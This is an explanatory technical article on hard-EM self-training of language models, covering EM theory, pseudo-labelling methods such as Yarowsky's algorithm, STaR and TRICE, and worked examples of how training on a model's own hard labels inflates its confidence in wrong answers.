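# Hard-EM self-training of language models: how a model trained on its own labels can amplify its errors

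## Expectation-maximisation, self-training and pseudo-labels

Hard-EM self-training is a method for training a language model on examples that nobody has labelled. The model supplies the labels itself. People turn to it where raw text is plentiful and human labelling is slow or expensive. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. The loop has four steps:

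1. Start with a model that can already do the task to some degree, usually because someone trained it on a few examples with gold labels (labels known to be right, or trusted as such, from a source outside the model).
2. Run the model over a pool of unlabelled items and give each item the single label that has the highest probability under the model.
3. Refit the model on those labels as though they were correct.
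4. Return to step 2 with the refitted model, and stop when the labels no longer change or some other rule calls a halt.

A label from step 2 is a pseudo-label, and one pass through steps 2 and 3 is a round. Self-training is the broader term for any scheme in which a model learns from pseudo-labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. The weakness is in step 3, which gives a wrong pseudo-label the same weight as a right one.

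In 1995, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* trained a classifier to decide whether the word "plant" in a sentence meant a living thing or a factory. The corpus held 7,538 unlabelled uses of the word. Yarowsky chose two seed words, labelling the 82 uses that occurred with "life" as "living" and the 106 that occurred with "manufacturing" as "factory". That left 7,350 uses, about 98% of the total, unlabelled. A simple classifier then searched the seed examples for other neighbouring words that indicated one of the senses, and ranked them by how strongly they favoured it. A nearby "animal" indicated the living sense, and a nearby "equipment" or "employee" indicated the factory. Yarowsky applied this list to the whole corpus, added every use that the classifier labelled with a probability above a threshold, and trained again on the larger set. The new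 labels revealed more clues, which the classifier used to label more of the corpus. By the end, "plant growth" and a nearby "car" were at the top of the list, and the seed words had dropped off it. Accuracy in Yarowsky's tests exceeded 96%.

The program learned from the corpus that equipment goes with factories, because sentences about manufacturing plants also tend to mention equipment. Two seed words were then enough to label the two groups. This reliance on patterns in the corpus also limits the method. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) conclude in their survey, *Self-Training*, that unlabelled data help only where the distribution of the inputs is related to the labels. Self-training methods usually assume that items in the same dense cluster share a label. Where clusters don't match labels, the loop spreads a wrong label through a cluster as easily as a right one.

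Yarowsky's procedure was more cautious than plain hard EM, which labels every item in every round. It left uses below the threshold unlabelled, and it could change a label it had already given by applying an optional rule based on the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document.

### The terms

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the product of these probabilities along a sequence is the probability of the whole sequence. To classify an item, one puts it in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the candidate labels as continuations. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make these target texts more probable. In self-training, the targets are pseudo-labels.

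The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the observed data x, treated as a function of θ. A hidden variable y is an unobserved quantity in the model. In the example, y is the sense of each "plant". The posterior, p(y | x, θ), is the model's distribution over y given x. For a sentence about a plant that closed after talks with a union, the posterior might be 0.9 for "factory" and 0.1 for "living".

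Two more quantities complete the kit. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution q is:

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

With two labels it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for 0.9 against 0.1, and zero when one label has all the probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q lies from another distribution p:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

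### One function, two steps

Maximum-likelihood fitting means finding the θ that makes log p(x | θ) as large as possible. A hidden y makes this awkward, because p(x | θ) is then a sum over every possible value of y, and the logarithm of a sum does not break into simple pieces. With y in hand, the fit would usually be easy. EM gets round the difficulty by carrying along a provisional distribution q over the hidden labels and working on a function of both unknowns:

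F(q, θ) = E_q[log p(x, y | θ)] + H(q)

Here E_q is an average over labels drawn from q. The joint probability p(x, y | θ) equals p(y | x, θ) times p(x | θ), so its logarithm is a sum of two terms. One of them, log p(x | θ), does not involve y, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The other combines with the entropy:

F(q, θ) = log p(x | θ) + Σ q(y) log [p(y | x, θ) / q(y)]

F(q, θ) = log p(x | θ) − KL(q, p(y | x, θ))

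Since the divergence is never negative, F never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the two are equal only when q is the posterior. In *EM Methods for Finite Mixtures*, Celeux (2018) prints a plus sign before the divergence instead of a minus. This must be a mistake, because F would then be at or above the log-likelihood, and increasing it would move q away from the posterior. Teh derives the identity with the minus sign in the lecture slides *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*.

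The E-step holds θ fixed and raises F by changing q. Only the divergence depends on q, so the best choice is the posterior, which makes the divergence zero. The M-step holds q fixed and raises F by changing θ. The entropy does not depend on θ, so this step maximises E_q[log p(x, y | θ)], which is an ordinary fit with weighted labels. The sentence about the closed plant enters the training data twice, once as "factory" with weight 0.9 and once as "living" with weight 0.1. This is standard, or soft, EM. Hard EM uses the same loop but puts all of q's probability on the most probable label.

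For soft EM a chain of three comparisons shows why the likelihood cannot fall:

log p(x | θ_old) = F(q_new, θ_old) ≤ F(q_new, θ_new) ≤ log p(x | θ_new)

The equality holds because the E-step sets q to the posterior, which makes F equal to the log-likelihood. The first inequality holds because the M-step never lowers F, and the second because F never exceeds the log-likelihood. Hard EM puts all of q's probability on one label, which seldom matches the posterior, so the equality usually fails and hard EM loses the guarantee that the likelihood never decreases.

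Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, open with a simple example in which 197 animals fall into four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model with one unknown, π, gives the categories probabilities of 1/2 + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4. Because the first probability is a sum, they treat the first category as two merged categories, with probabilities 1/2 and π/4. The hidden variable is which of these two categories each of the 125 animals belongs to.

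If π starts at 0.5, the E-step gives each of the 125 animals a probability of 0.125/0.625, or 0.2, of belonging to the π/4 part, which makes 25 expected animals. The M-step adds these to the 34 in the last category, for 59 out of the 97 animals that carry information about π, so the new estimate is 59/97, or 0.608. The next two rounds give 0.624 and 0.626, and the estimates converge to 0.627. Hard labels would do badly on this problem. The part with probability 1/2 is more likely than the π/4 part whatever π is, so hard labels would assign all 125 animals to it and give an estimate of 34/72, or 0.47, from any starting point.

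### What the guarantee leaves open

Dempster and colleagues proved that the likelihood never falls even when the M-step only improves the fit instead of finding the best one. They called this version generalised EM. It is relevant to large neural networks because fine-tuning stops after a limited number of optimisation steps without reaching an exact maximum.

They also wrote that their basic convergence results do not imply convergence to a maximum-likelihood estimate. When EM converges to some θ*, q is the posterior at θ*. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its slope is zero, and the slope of F equals the slope of the log-likelihood. The M-step has made the slope of F zero, so the slope of the log-likelihood is zero too. This makes θ* a stationary point of the log-likelihood, which may not be the maximum. Wu (1983), in *On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm*,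 gave conditions under which the limits of an EM sequence are stationary points, and showed that EM finds the maximum if the likelihood has a single peak and meets some smoothness conditions.

For most interesting models, the likelihood has many peaks. EM stops at the first fixed point it reaches, as Celeux notes, so the result depends on the starting point, sometimes severely. According to the 2016 paper *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, that fixed point may be far from any maximum. Noll (2026), in *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques*, lists worse cases, in which the parameters cycle, go to infinity while the likelihood converges, or end at a saddle point or even a local minimum of the likelihood. Some likelihoods also have no upper bound. Teh points out that in a mixture of Gaussians, one Gaussian can shrink onto a single data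 point and increase the likelihood without limit.

A gap that matters more for self-training is that the likelihood measures how well the model accounts for x but has no term for whether the hidden labels are right. A toy model in Teh's slides shows this gap. It has two bell curves with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. The only unknown is π, the share of data that comes from the right-hand curve, and the data set is a single point at 0.3.

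If π again starts at 0.5, the E-step gives the right-hand curve a posterior of 0.65, because the point is e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as probable under that curve. With only one data point, the M-step then sets π to 0.65. Each further round multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so the posterior rises to 0.77, then 0.86, and reaches 0.95 in the fifth round on its way to 1. The likelihood rises every time, as the theorem guarantees, but every round after the first counts the same point again without new evidence. If the point came from the left-hand curve, which had a 35% chance under the starting model, EM has become nearly certain of a wrong label. Hard EM makes the same error in one round. One data point is an extreme case, and in a larger sample the other points would limit how far π moves.

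Many classifiers model only the label given the text, so they have no p(x | θ) to raise. Language models are commonly fine-tuned this way on prompts and answers. Soft EM on unlabelled items does not change such a model, because the M-step fits it to its own posterior, which it already matches. Hard labels do change it, because they set the target probability to 1 where the model's own was perhaps 0.6. Amini and colleagues observe that pseudo-labelling the entire pool at once yields a classifier that performs identically to the first, and they give this as the reason self-training usually labels only part of the pool in each round. The performance is strictly identical only if the refitted classifier reproduces every label it trained on, and even then the probabilities behind its predictions can change.

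In practice, the gold-labelled examples usually stay in the training set. Amini and colleagues write the standard loss as the average loss on gold labels, plus γ times the average loss on pseudo-labels, plus a penalty on model complexity. The constant γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. *Align-Consistency* (2026), a speech recognition paper, gives a similar loss for an earlier method and interprets training as alternately optimising the pseudo-labels and the parameters, which is effectively hard EM.

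### Two forms of error amplification

Error amplification is a rise, caused by self-training, in a model's error rate or in its confidence in wrong answers. Either can change without the other. Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 80 right. If it gets 75 right after three rounds, self-training has added errors. If it still gets the same 80 right, but its average probability for the 20 wrong labels has risen from 0.6 to 0.95, self-training has amplified its errors without changing its accuracy. Anyone who tracks only accuracy will miss this change. It matters because a rule that discards labels with a probability below 0.9 would have removed a typical error at the start but would now keep it.

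*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that self-training lowered the accuracy of a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. For each item, the model generated seven chains of reasoning, each with an answer. The researchers kept the samples above a confidence threshold of 0.5, took the consensus answer as a hard pseudo-label, fine-tuned the model on the matching chains, and repeated the process with the updated model. They suggest that a small model may produce such similar chains that training on them concentrates probability on the same few tokens and reinforces early mistakes, but they did not isolate the cause. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which pseudo-labels improved larger language models, so the result does not show that self-training fails in general.

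*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), another study of speech recognition, measured this growth of confidence for words that the pseudo-labels got wrong. Before training, such a word appeared in 10 to 30% of the transcripts sampled from the model. After supervised fine-tuning on the pseudo-labels, it appeared in more than 95%. The student copied these mistakes from a teacher model, so the study measured step 3, which a loop repeats, and not a full loop over many rounds. The tendency of a wrong pseudo-label to make the model more likely to give that label again is called confirmation bias.

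### From pattern detectors to language models

Self-training is older than the name EM. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, compared a pattern detector that learned from a teacher with one that learned from its own output instead. Scudder found that the self-taught machine does not converge to the optimal detector, but performs almost as well in any practical case. Dempster and colleagues named EM in 1977 and gave it a general theory, noting that others had proposed it many times in special circumstances. Yarowsky (1995), working on word senses, mentioned variants of EM as another way to achieve similar ends. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, a revision of a 1993 draft, showed that both steps of EM maximise the same function, and used this to justify versions that update the distribution for only one hidden variable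 at a time. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces the term "pseudo-label" to Lee's 2013 paper of that name.

Self-training of language models uses much the same loop. The thesis *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a version in which a teacher model labels the data, a student trains on the labels, and the student becomes the teacher for the next round. The labels have become much longer. Yarowsky's program chose between two senses of a word, whereas the pseudo-label in the product-attribute experiment was a chain of reasoning ending in an answer.

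## Setting up the problem: which variable is hidden

A solution consists of a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Some data sets contain questions with their correct answers but no worked solutions, so only the reasoning is hidden. Others contain only questions, so the answer is hidden too. Researchers describe training on both kinds of data as EM, and both use similar code, which samples solutions, keeps some of them, fine-tunes the model on those, and repeats. The two cases differ in how the code chooses which solutions to keep.

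*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses, then tips 20% of the total. The right answer is $108, but one of the solutions sampled from the model leaves out the appetiser and gets $96. Suppose a model answers $96 in 60% of its samples and $108 in the other 40%. If the data set contains the right answer, the loop keeps the $108 solutions, and training on them improves the model. Without the right answer, the loop has to rely on the model's most common answer, so it keeps the $96 solutions and training makes the model worse.

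### Known answers, hidden reasoning

Let x be the question, y its known answer and z the reasoning. A model can reach y by many routes, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z, y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because z ranges over every possible text. The E-step asks for the posterior p(z | x, y), which is the distribution over routes given that they end in y. Sampling provides it without the sum. Assume that each piece of reasoning ends by stating its answer, so that z settles what the answer is. Then:

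1. Sample z from the model. A particular z comes up with probability p(z | x).
2. Keep z if it ends in y and discard it otherwise. The probability of drawing and keeping a particular z is p(z | x) if it ends in y and zero if it doesn't. In both cases this equals p(z, y | x).
3. Add these up over every z. The total, p(y | x), is the probability of keeping a sample at all.
4. Divide. Among the kept samples, z has the share p(z, y | x) / p(y | x), which is the definition of p(z | x, y).

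In the restaurant example, 40% of samples reach $108. Suppose 30% do so by multiplying the bill by 1.2 and 10% by working out the tip separately. Filtering out the wrong answers raises these shares to 75% and 25% but keeps their ratio at 3:1. The filter also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which is common on multiple-choice questions.

The M-step then fine-tunes the model on the kept solutions. Writing ∇ for the gradient (the direction in which a change of θ raises a quantity fastest), Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive

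∇log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) ∇log p(z | x)

The average gradient over correct solutions equals the gradient of the log-likelihood of the known answer. Exact EM would use the whole posterior for every question and fully refit the model.

### STaR and TRICE

STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", is an early version of this loop. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples, and the model wrote one rationale (step-by-step reasoning) for each question. They discarded rationales with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the new model. For questions the model got wrong, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asked again. If the new rationale reached that answer, they added it to the training set without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday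 knowledge, STaR reached 72.5% accuracy with the hints and 68.8% without them. GPT-J fine-tuned directly on the answers reached 60.0%.

Among other departures from exact EM, STaR uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces one rationale instead of a random sample. When that rationale leads to the correct answer, it is roughly the most probable one in the posterior, because filtering out wrong answers doesn't change the ranking of the rationales that remain. STaR is therefore close to hard EM over the reasoning, with gold labels used to check the answer. Zelikman and colleagues chose greedy decoding because more random sampling produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on those made the models worse.

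The hinted rationales also depart from exact EM, because they come from a differently prompted model and STaR does not reweight them to correct for this. STaR drops any question for which it has no correct rationale, whereas exact EM has a posterior for every question the model can solve, however rarely. The final training sets covered 86.7% of the questions in CommonsenseQA but only 28.7% of those in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

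Phan and colleagues designed TRICE to stay closer to the posterior. It stores one rationale for each question, starting with one written by a model that can see the answer. At each training step, the current model proposes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one only if it is correct. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a series of random updates whose long-run distribution is the posterior. A question that the model solves 5% of the time gets a new rationale about once in 20 attempts, and in between it stays in the training set with its old one. TRICE is still approximate. The parameters keep changing, so an old rationale is a sample from an earlier model's posterior, and each M-step is a single gradient step.

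The comparison used PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, with training limited to a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. On 27 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, average accuracy was 62.0% with STaR, 64.6% with plain rejection sampling (the four steps above) and 72.8% with TRICE. On GSM8K, STaR reached 53.5%, TRICE 74.7% and rejection sampling 77.9%. Rejection sampling therefore beat TRICE on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues write that TRICE outperforms it on both benchmarks. The GSM8K results favour sampling from the posterior over STaR's shortcuts, since both methods that do so beat STaR by more than 20 points.

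Their explanation is that STaR memorises its rationales. By the end of the last round on BIG-Bench Hard, training loss on 19 of the 27 tasks was so low that the model reproduced its stored rationales with a typical probability of about 99%. Greedy decoding would then return the same texts in the next round. EM ordinarily holds the rationales fixed during an M-step, but with only one rationale per question, the model has little to learn except its wording.

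### Which questions count

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 derive reasoning training from EM or from the likelihood it maximises, and they disagree about how much a hard question should count. Exact EM for known answers raises the average of log p(y | x). Standard reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, raises the average of p(y | x) itself. The two gradients differ by a factor:

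∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x)

Under reinforcement learning, a question the model solves 2% of the time therefore has one twenty-fifth the weight of one it solves half the time. Phan and colleagues blamed this weighting for STaR's neglect of hard questions. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived it again for fine-tuning on filtered samples. They called the bias previously unnoticed, although Phan and colleagues had described it in 2023.

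*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the bias by dividing by the number of correct samples rather than all samples. With N samples per question, the expected gradient is then ∇log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is p(y | x). This factor is the chance of at least one correct sample. For the question with a 2% success rate, it is 0.15 with 8 samples and 0.87 with 100. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) redistributes a fixed number of samples to make the factor roughly equal across questions. It isn't settled whether the logarithm is always the right target. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that it has a natural reading as maximum likelihood only when each question has a single correct answer.

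*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) starts from the logarithm of the average reward instead of TRICE's average of logarithms, which brings back the extra weight on easy questions. The E-step weights each sampled solution by its reward, and the M-step fits the model to the weighted solutions. A theorem guarantees that exact E-steps followed by improving M-steps never lower the expected reward. But the practical algorithm also subtracts the average reward of each batch. Wrong solutions then get negative weights, which no posterior can have, and the theorem no longer applies. The algorithm still performed about as well as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It scored 88.8% on GSM8K with one 7-billion-parameter model, against 86.7% for GRPO, and 80.8% on harder problems with a 14-billion-parameter model, against 81.6% for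 GRPO.

Filtering wastes most samples when correct ones are rare. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a second model that sees the answer and proposes reasoning that leads to it. When they withheld the answer from this second model, the final model's average on maths benchmarks fell from 55.7% to 48.2%. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) brings the answer into the sampling for the same reason. However, a model that sees the answer may work backwards from it and produce reasoning that doesn't support it. Phan and colleagues tried and rejected a method in which the helper model reasoned as usual, right or wrong, and then added the correct answer at the end.

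### What the E-step added in PromptCoT 2.0

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, used EM to write new training problems. They started with existing maths and programming problems and the concepts each one involved. The hidden variable was a rationale for turning the concepts into the problem. One model proposed rationales and another wrote problems. In the E-step, they drew eight rationales for each problem, picked the one with the highest joint probability of rationale and problem under the writing model, and fine-tuned the proposing model on it. In the M-step, they trained the writing model on rationales decoded greedily from the proposing model. Their equations use a distribution over rationales, but both steps keep only one rationale per problem, so in practice the procedure is close to hard EM.

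One test compared updating the rationales with the E-step to sampling them once and keeping them fixed. With the E-step, the writing model's loss on the known problems fell faster and ended substantially lower. This is limited evidence that the new problems were better, because the E-step selects rationales partly by how probable they make the known problems.

In a separate test, removing the whole EM stage lowered the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting problems, with solutions from a stronger model, on all six benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 59.0% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, which is a difference of about two of the 30 problems. On one set of programming problems, it fell from 53.4% to 44.9%. These results show that the EM stage helped, but they don't separate the effect of the E-step from that of the extra training in the M-step.

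The new maths problems had no known answers, so the answers were now hidden as well as the reasoning. For the experiments in which models learned from their own attempts, Zhao and colleagues used the majority vote of eight solutions from a strong model as the answer key.

### Hidden answers

The word "unlabelled" often obscures this distinction. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Li and Lu, 2024), the "unlabeled" data set includes the gold answer to every question and lacks only the rationales. The loop discards any rationale whose answer differs from the gold one. *Better, Faster* (2026) also assumes gold answers for a data set it calls unlabelled, but replaces them with majority votes in an additional experiment. The voted answers still brought an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than the gold answers did. A reported success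 with unlabelled data may therefore depend on having a gold answer for every question.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without gold answers. They sampled 32 solutions from the model for each question in several training sets, took the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and trained on every solution that gave that answer. Earlier that year, Zelikman and colleagues had suggested using a majority vote in place of known answers. With majority voting over samples both before and after training, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 63.4% to 67.9% on ANLI-A3, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The model did have some outside help, because people had written the worked examples in the prompt.

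The method needs the vote to be right most of the time. Huang and colleagues found that it was more often right when more solutions agreed with it. They kept every agreeing solution, so a question with 30 of 32 votes for the majority answer added three times as many solutions to the training set as one with 10, which reduced the influence of doubtful labels. They could check that accuracy rose with agreement only because GSM8K has gold answers. On a pool without gold answers, a user has to assume that it does.

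In EM terms, a pseudo-label ŷ now replaces y. Filtering draws from p(z | x, ŷ), and fine-tuning raises log p(ŷ | x). The earlier derivation still holds when ŷ is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) justifies a self-rewarding method with a lower bound on the log-probability of an answer, treating the reasoning as hidden. That bound likewise holds for wrong answers, so it can't explain why the model's own answers would be good targets.

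### Why soft labels leave the model unchanged

Soft EM, as noted earlier, does not change a purely conditional model, which has p_θ(y | x) but no p(x). The proof starts with the likelihood. A gold-labelled item contributes log p_θ(y | x) to the log-likelihood, and training can raise it. For an unlabelled item, one has to sum over the labels it might have:

log Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = log 1 = 0

This is true for every θ, so the item gives no reason to prefer one θ to another. Soft EM respects this. With the model's current probabilities, p_old(y | x), as soft labels, the M-step maximises Σ_y p_old(y | x) log p_θ(y | x). At the starting point, where p_θ equals p_old, the gradient is

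Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p_θ(y | x) = ∇Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality uses ∇log p = ∇p / p. The point where the gradient is zero is the maximum because the M-step's objective equals −H(p_old) − KL(p_old, p_θ), and the divergence is zero at the starting point and positive for any θ that gives different predictions. The M-step therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does every later round.

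Adding gold labels to the training mix makes little difference here. When the loop converges, the soft pseudo-labels contribute zero gradient, so the gradient from the gold labels must also be zero. The unlabelled pool can slow convergence, but any point where the loop converges is also a stationary point of training on the gold labels alone.

The proof also covers reasoning, with the pair (z, y) in place of y. If someone samples solutions from the model and trains on all of them, the expected gradient at the start is zero, so only random noise changes the model. Any systematic change must come from a rule that favors some outputs over others. Gold answers provide such a rule from outside the model, while hard EM favors the outputs to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

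### Hard labels and entropy

Training on a hard pseudo-label ŷ gives the gradient ∇log p_θ(ŷ | x), which generally isn't zero until the model assigns ŷ a probability of 1. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* (2012) gives an objective that explains the difference from soft EM. For an unlabelled item with label distribution q, the objective is H(q) + KL(q, p_θ). Soft EM on a conditional model minimises only the divergence, which is zero when q matches the model. With the entropy added, the objective is smallest when q puts all its probability on the model's most likely label, ŷ. It then equals −log p_θ(ŷ | x), which falls as the model becomes more confident in ŷ.

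This is closely related to entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004. As *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018) describes it, training minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled items along with the usual loss on labelled ones. *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022) notes that choosing the most probable class as a pseudo-label does this implicitly. Both methods reward certainty whether or not the label is right, but they don't push equally hard. With two labels, one can compute the gradient on the log-odds of the favoured label:

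| Probability of the favoured label | Soft label | Entropy minimisation | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Training on hard labels changes the model's predictions most on examples where it is nearly undecided. If its probabilities are at all accurate, those are the labels most likely to be wrong. Entropy minimisation, by contrast, barely changes the predictions on these examples.

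Both methods assume, like self-training in general, that items in the same cluster share a label. If so, confident predictions keep the boundary between labels out of the crowded regions. But *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) warns that a flexible network can lower its entropy by bending the boundary around a few individual points, which appears to have happened in one of the paper's synthetic tests. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes an even easier way for the network to lower its entropy, which is to make its raw output scores larger. A model that gives every item the same label with certainty also has zero entropy. Large language models are flexible enough to do all of these things, so a fall in entropy during self-training is not evidence that the labels have improved.

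### When unlabelled text does carry information

The proof fails for a generative classifier, which models how each label produces text. The likelihood of an unlabelled text is then

p(x | θ) = Σ_y p(y | θ) p(x | y, θ)

and this does depend on θ, because the probabilities add up to one over all possible texts and labels, not over the labels of one text. Soft EM can raise it. In the case of Yarowsky's "plant", a generative model could fit the corpus better by making "equipment" more probable in sentences about factories, and this would change its labels for other sentences. A better fit doesn't have to mean more confident labels. *Deep Dive into Semi-Supervised ELBO for Improving Classification Performance* (2021) reports that the classifier's entropy increased when the researchers trained a generative model of this type, and they had to add a separate term to control it.

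The effect of soft EM on a language model depends on whether the label y comes before or after the text x. If the label comes after the text, the joint probability is p(x) p(y | x). Summing over labels leaves p(x), so soft EM amounts to further training on raw text, which can affect label predictions only through shared parameters. If the label comes first, the joint probability is p(y) p(x | y), and the model is a generative classifier that can use its soft labels to learn from unlabelled text. The first case is more common because prompts usually put the question before the answer.

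## Assigning labels: greedy, soft, sampled or by vote

A purely conditional model learns nothing from its own soft labels, so self-training has to label the data in some other way. It can use hard EM, partly sharpen the soft labels, draw a label at random from the model's distribution, or take a vote among several sampled answers. These rules can lead to different models from the same starting point because they don't all maximise the same function.

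### What hard EM maximises

Hard EM treats the labels as unknowns to fit, just like the parameters. For items x_1, …, x_n, the objective is

max over θ and y_1, …, y_n of Σ log p(x_i, y_i | θ)

The labelling step holds θ fixed and picks the best y_i for each item separately. Since p(x_i | θ) is the same for every label, the best y_i is the one with the highest posterior. The refitting step holds the labels fixed and finds the best θ. Neither step can lower the sum. This is coordinate ascent, which improves one set of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. A finite pool has finitely many labellings, so if every refit is exact and ties are always broken the same way, the loop eventually produces the same labels twice in a row and stops.

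The likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the labels, whereas this objective counts only one label per item. With ŷ as the chosen label, the two differ by a single term:

log p(x, ŷ | θ) = log p(x | θ) + log p(ŷ | x, θ)

Hard EM therefore maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the model's confidence in its own label. The extra term is never positive, so the objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Lücke (2016) proves in *Truncated Variational Expectation Maximization* that hard EM optimises this bound. The likelihood may still fall, because a model can raise the bound just by becoming more confident in its labels.

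### The bias towards certainty

Suppose half of a very large population comes from N(−1, 1), a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1, and the other half from N(1, 1). Hard EM starts with the true parameters. Every point above zero is more likely to come from the right-hand curve, so hard EM labels those points "right" and the others "left". This gets 84.1% of the labels correct, the best any rule can do here.

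The refit is where things go wrong. The points labelled "right" lack the part of the right-hand curve that lies below zero, and they include the part of the left-hand curve that lies above it. Since the two curves are mirror images, this is the same as taking the right-hand curve and folding everything below zero over to the positive side. The mean moves outwards and the spread shrinks. With Φ(−1) = 0.159 for the share of a bell curve more than one standard deviation below its mean, the new values are

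mean = √(2/π) e^(−1/2) + 1 − 2Φ(−1) = 1.167

variance = 2 − 1.167² = 0.639

The log-odds that a point x belongs to the right-hand group are 2μx/σ², where ±μ are the means and σ² is the variance. Their slope rises from 2 to 3.65:

| | Truth | After hard EM |
|---|---|---|
| Means | ±1 | ±1.167 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.639 |
| Slope of the log-odds | 2 | 3.65 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Confidence at x = 1 | 0.88 | 0.975 |
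| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The boundary between the groups is still at zero, so the next round produces the same labels and the loop stops. The fitted model's predicted error rate is now 9%, but its actual error rate is 16%. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Soft EM would have stayed at the true parameters, which maximize the expected log-likelihood. Moving away from them cannot raise the expected log-likelihood, so the whole rise in hard EM's objective must come from the confidence term.

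Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013, first published in 1997) ran a similar experiment on 10,000 points in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*. Hard EM started from the true means of ±2 and standard deviations of 1.5, and converged after eight rounds to means of about ±2.13 and standard deviations of 1.34 and 1.30. The slope of the log-odds rose by nearly 40%, compared with 83% in the example above. Their groups overlapped less, with an unavoidable error rate of 9% instead of 16%.

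This fits a general statement by Celeux, who calls the method classification EM and writes that its bias increases with the overlap between the groups. With means of ±3 and variance 1, the bias almost vanishes, and the slope rises only from 6 to 6.03. Hard labels therefore harm a model's probabilities most on the tasks where its labels are least reliable.

Kearns and colleagues also found that hard EM can split one group into two. They drew all the data from one bell curve, N(0, 1), and fitted two curves with starting means of 0 and 100. When they fixed each curve's share at one half, hard EM split the data down the middle, with means of −0.77 and 0.82. This improved the objective because each curve had to describe only its own half. When they let hard EM estimate the shares as well, one curve took practically all the data. Estimating the shares adds a penalty for dividing the data, which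 cancels the gain from an even split. A classifier that assumes its labels are equally common may divide a single group in the same way.

### From soft to hard

The choice between soft and hard isn't all or nothing. Samdani, Chang and Roth, in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, put a constant γ in front of the entropy H(q) in F(q, θ), the function that soft EM maximises. The best q is then

q(y) ∝ p(y | x, θ)^(1/γ)

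where ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side to add up to one. At γ = 1 this is the posterior, and the method is soft EM. As γ goes to 0, the reward for entropy disappears and the most probable label takes everything, which is hard EM. In between, the formula divides the log-odds between any two labels by γ, so γ = 0.5 doubles them. For two labels, the favoured one gets these weights:

| Posterior (γ = 1) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 | Hard label (γ → 0) |
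|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

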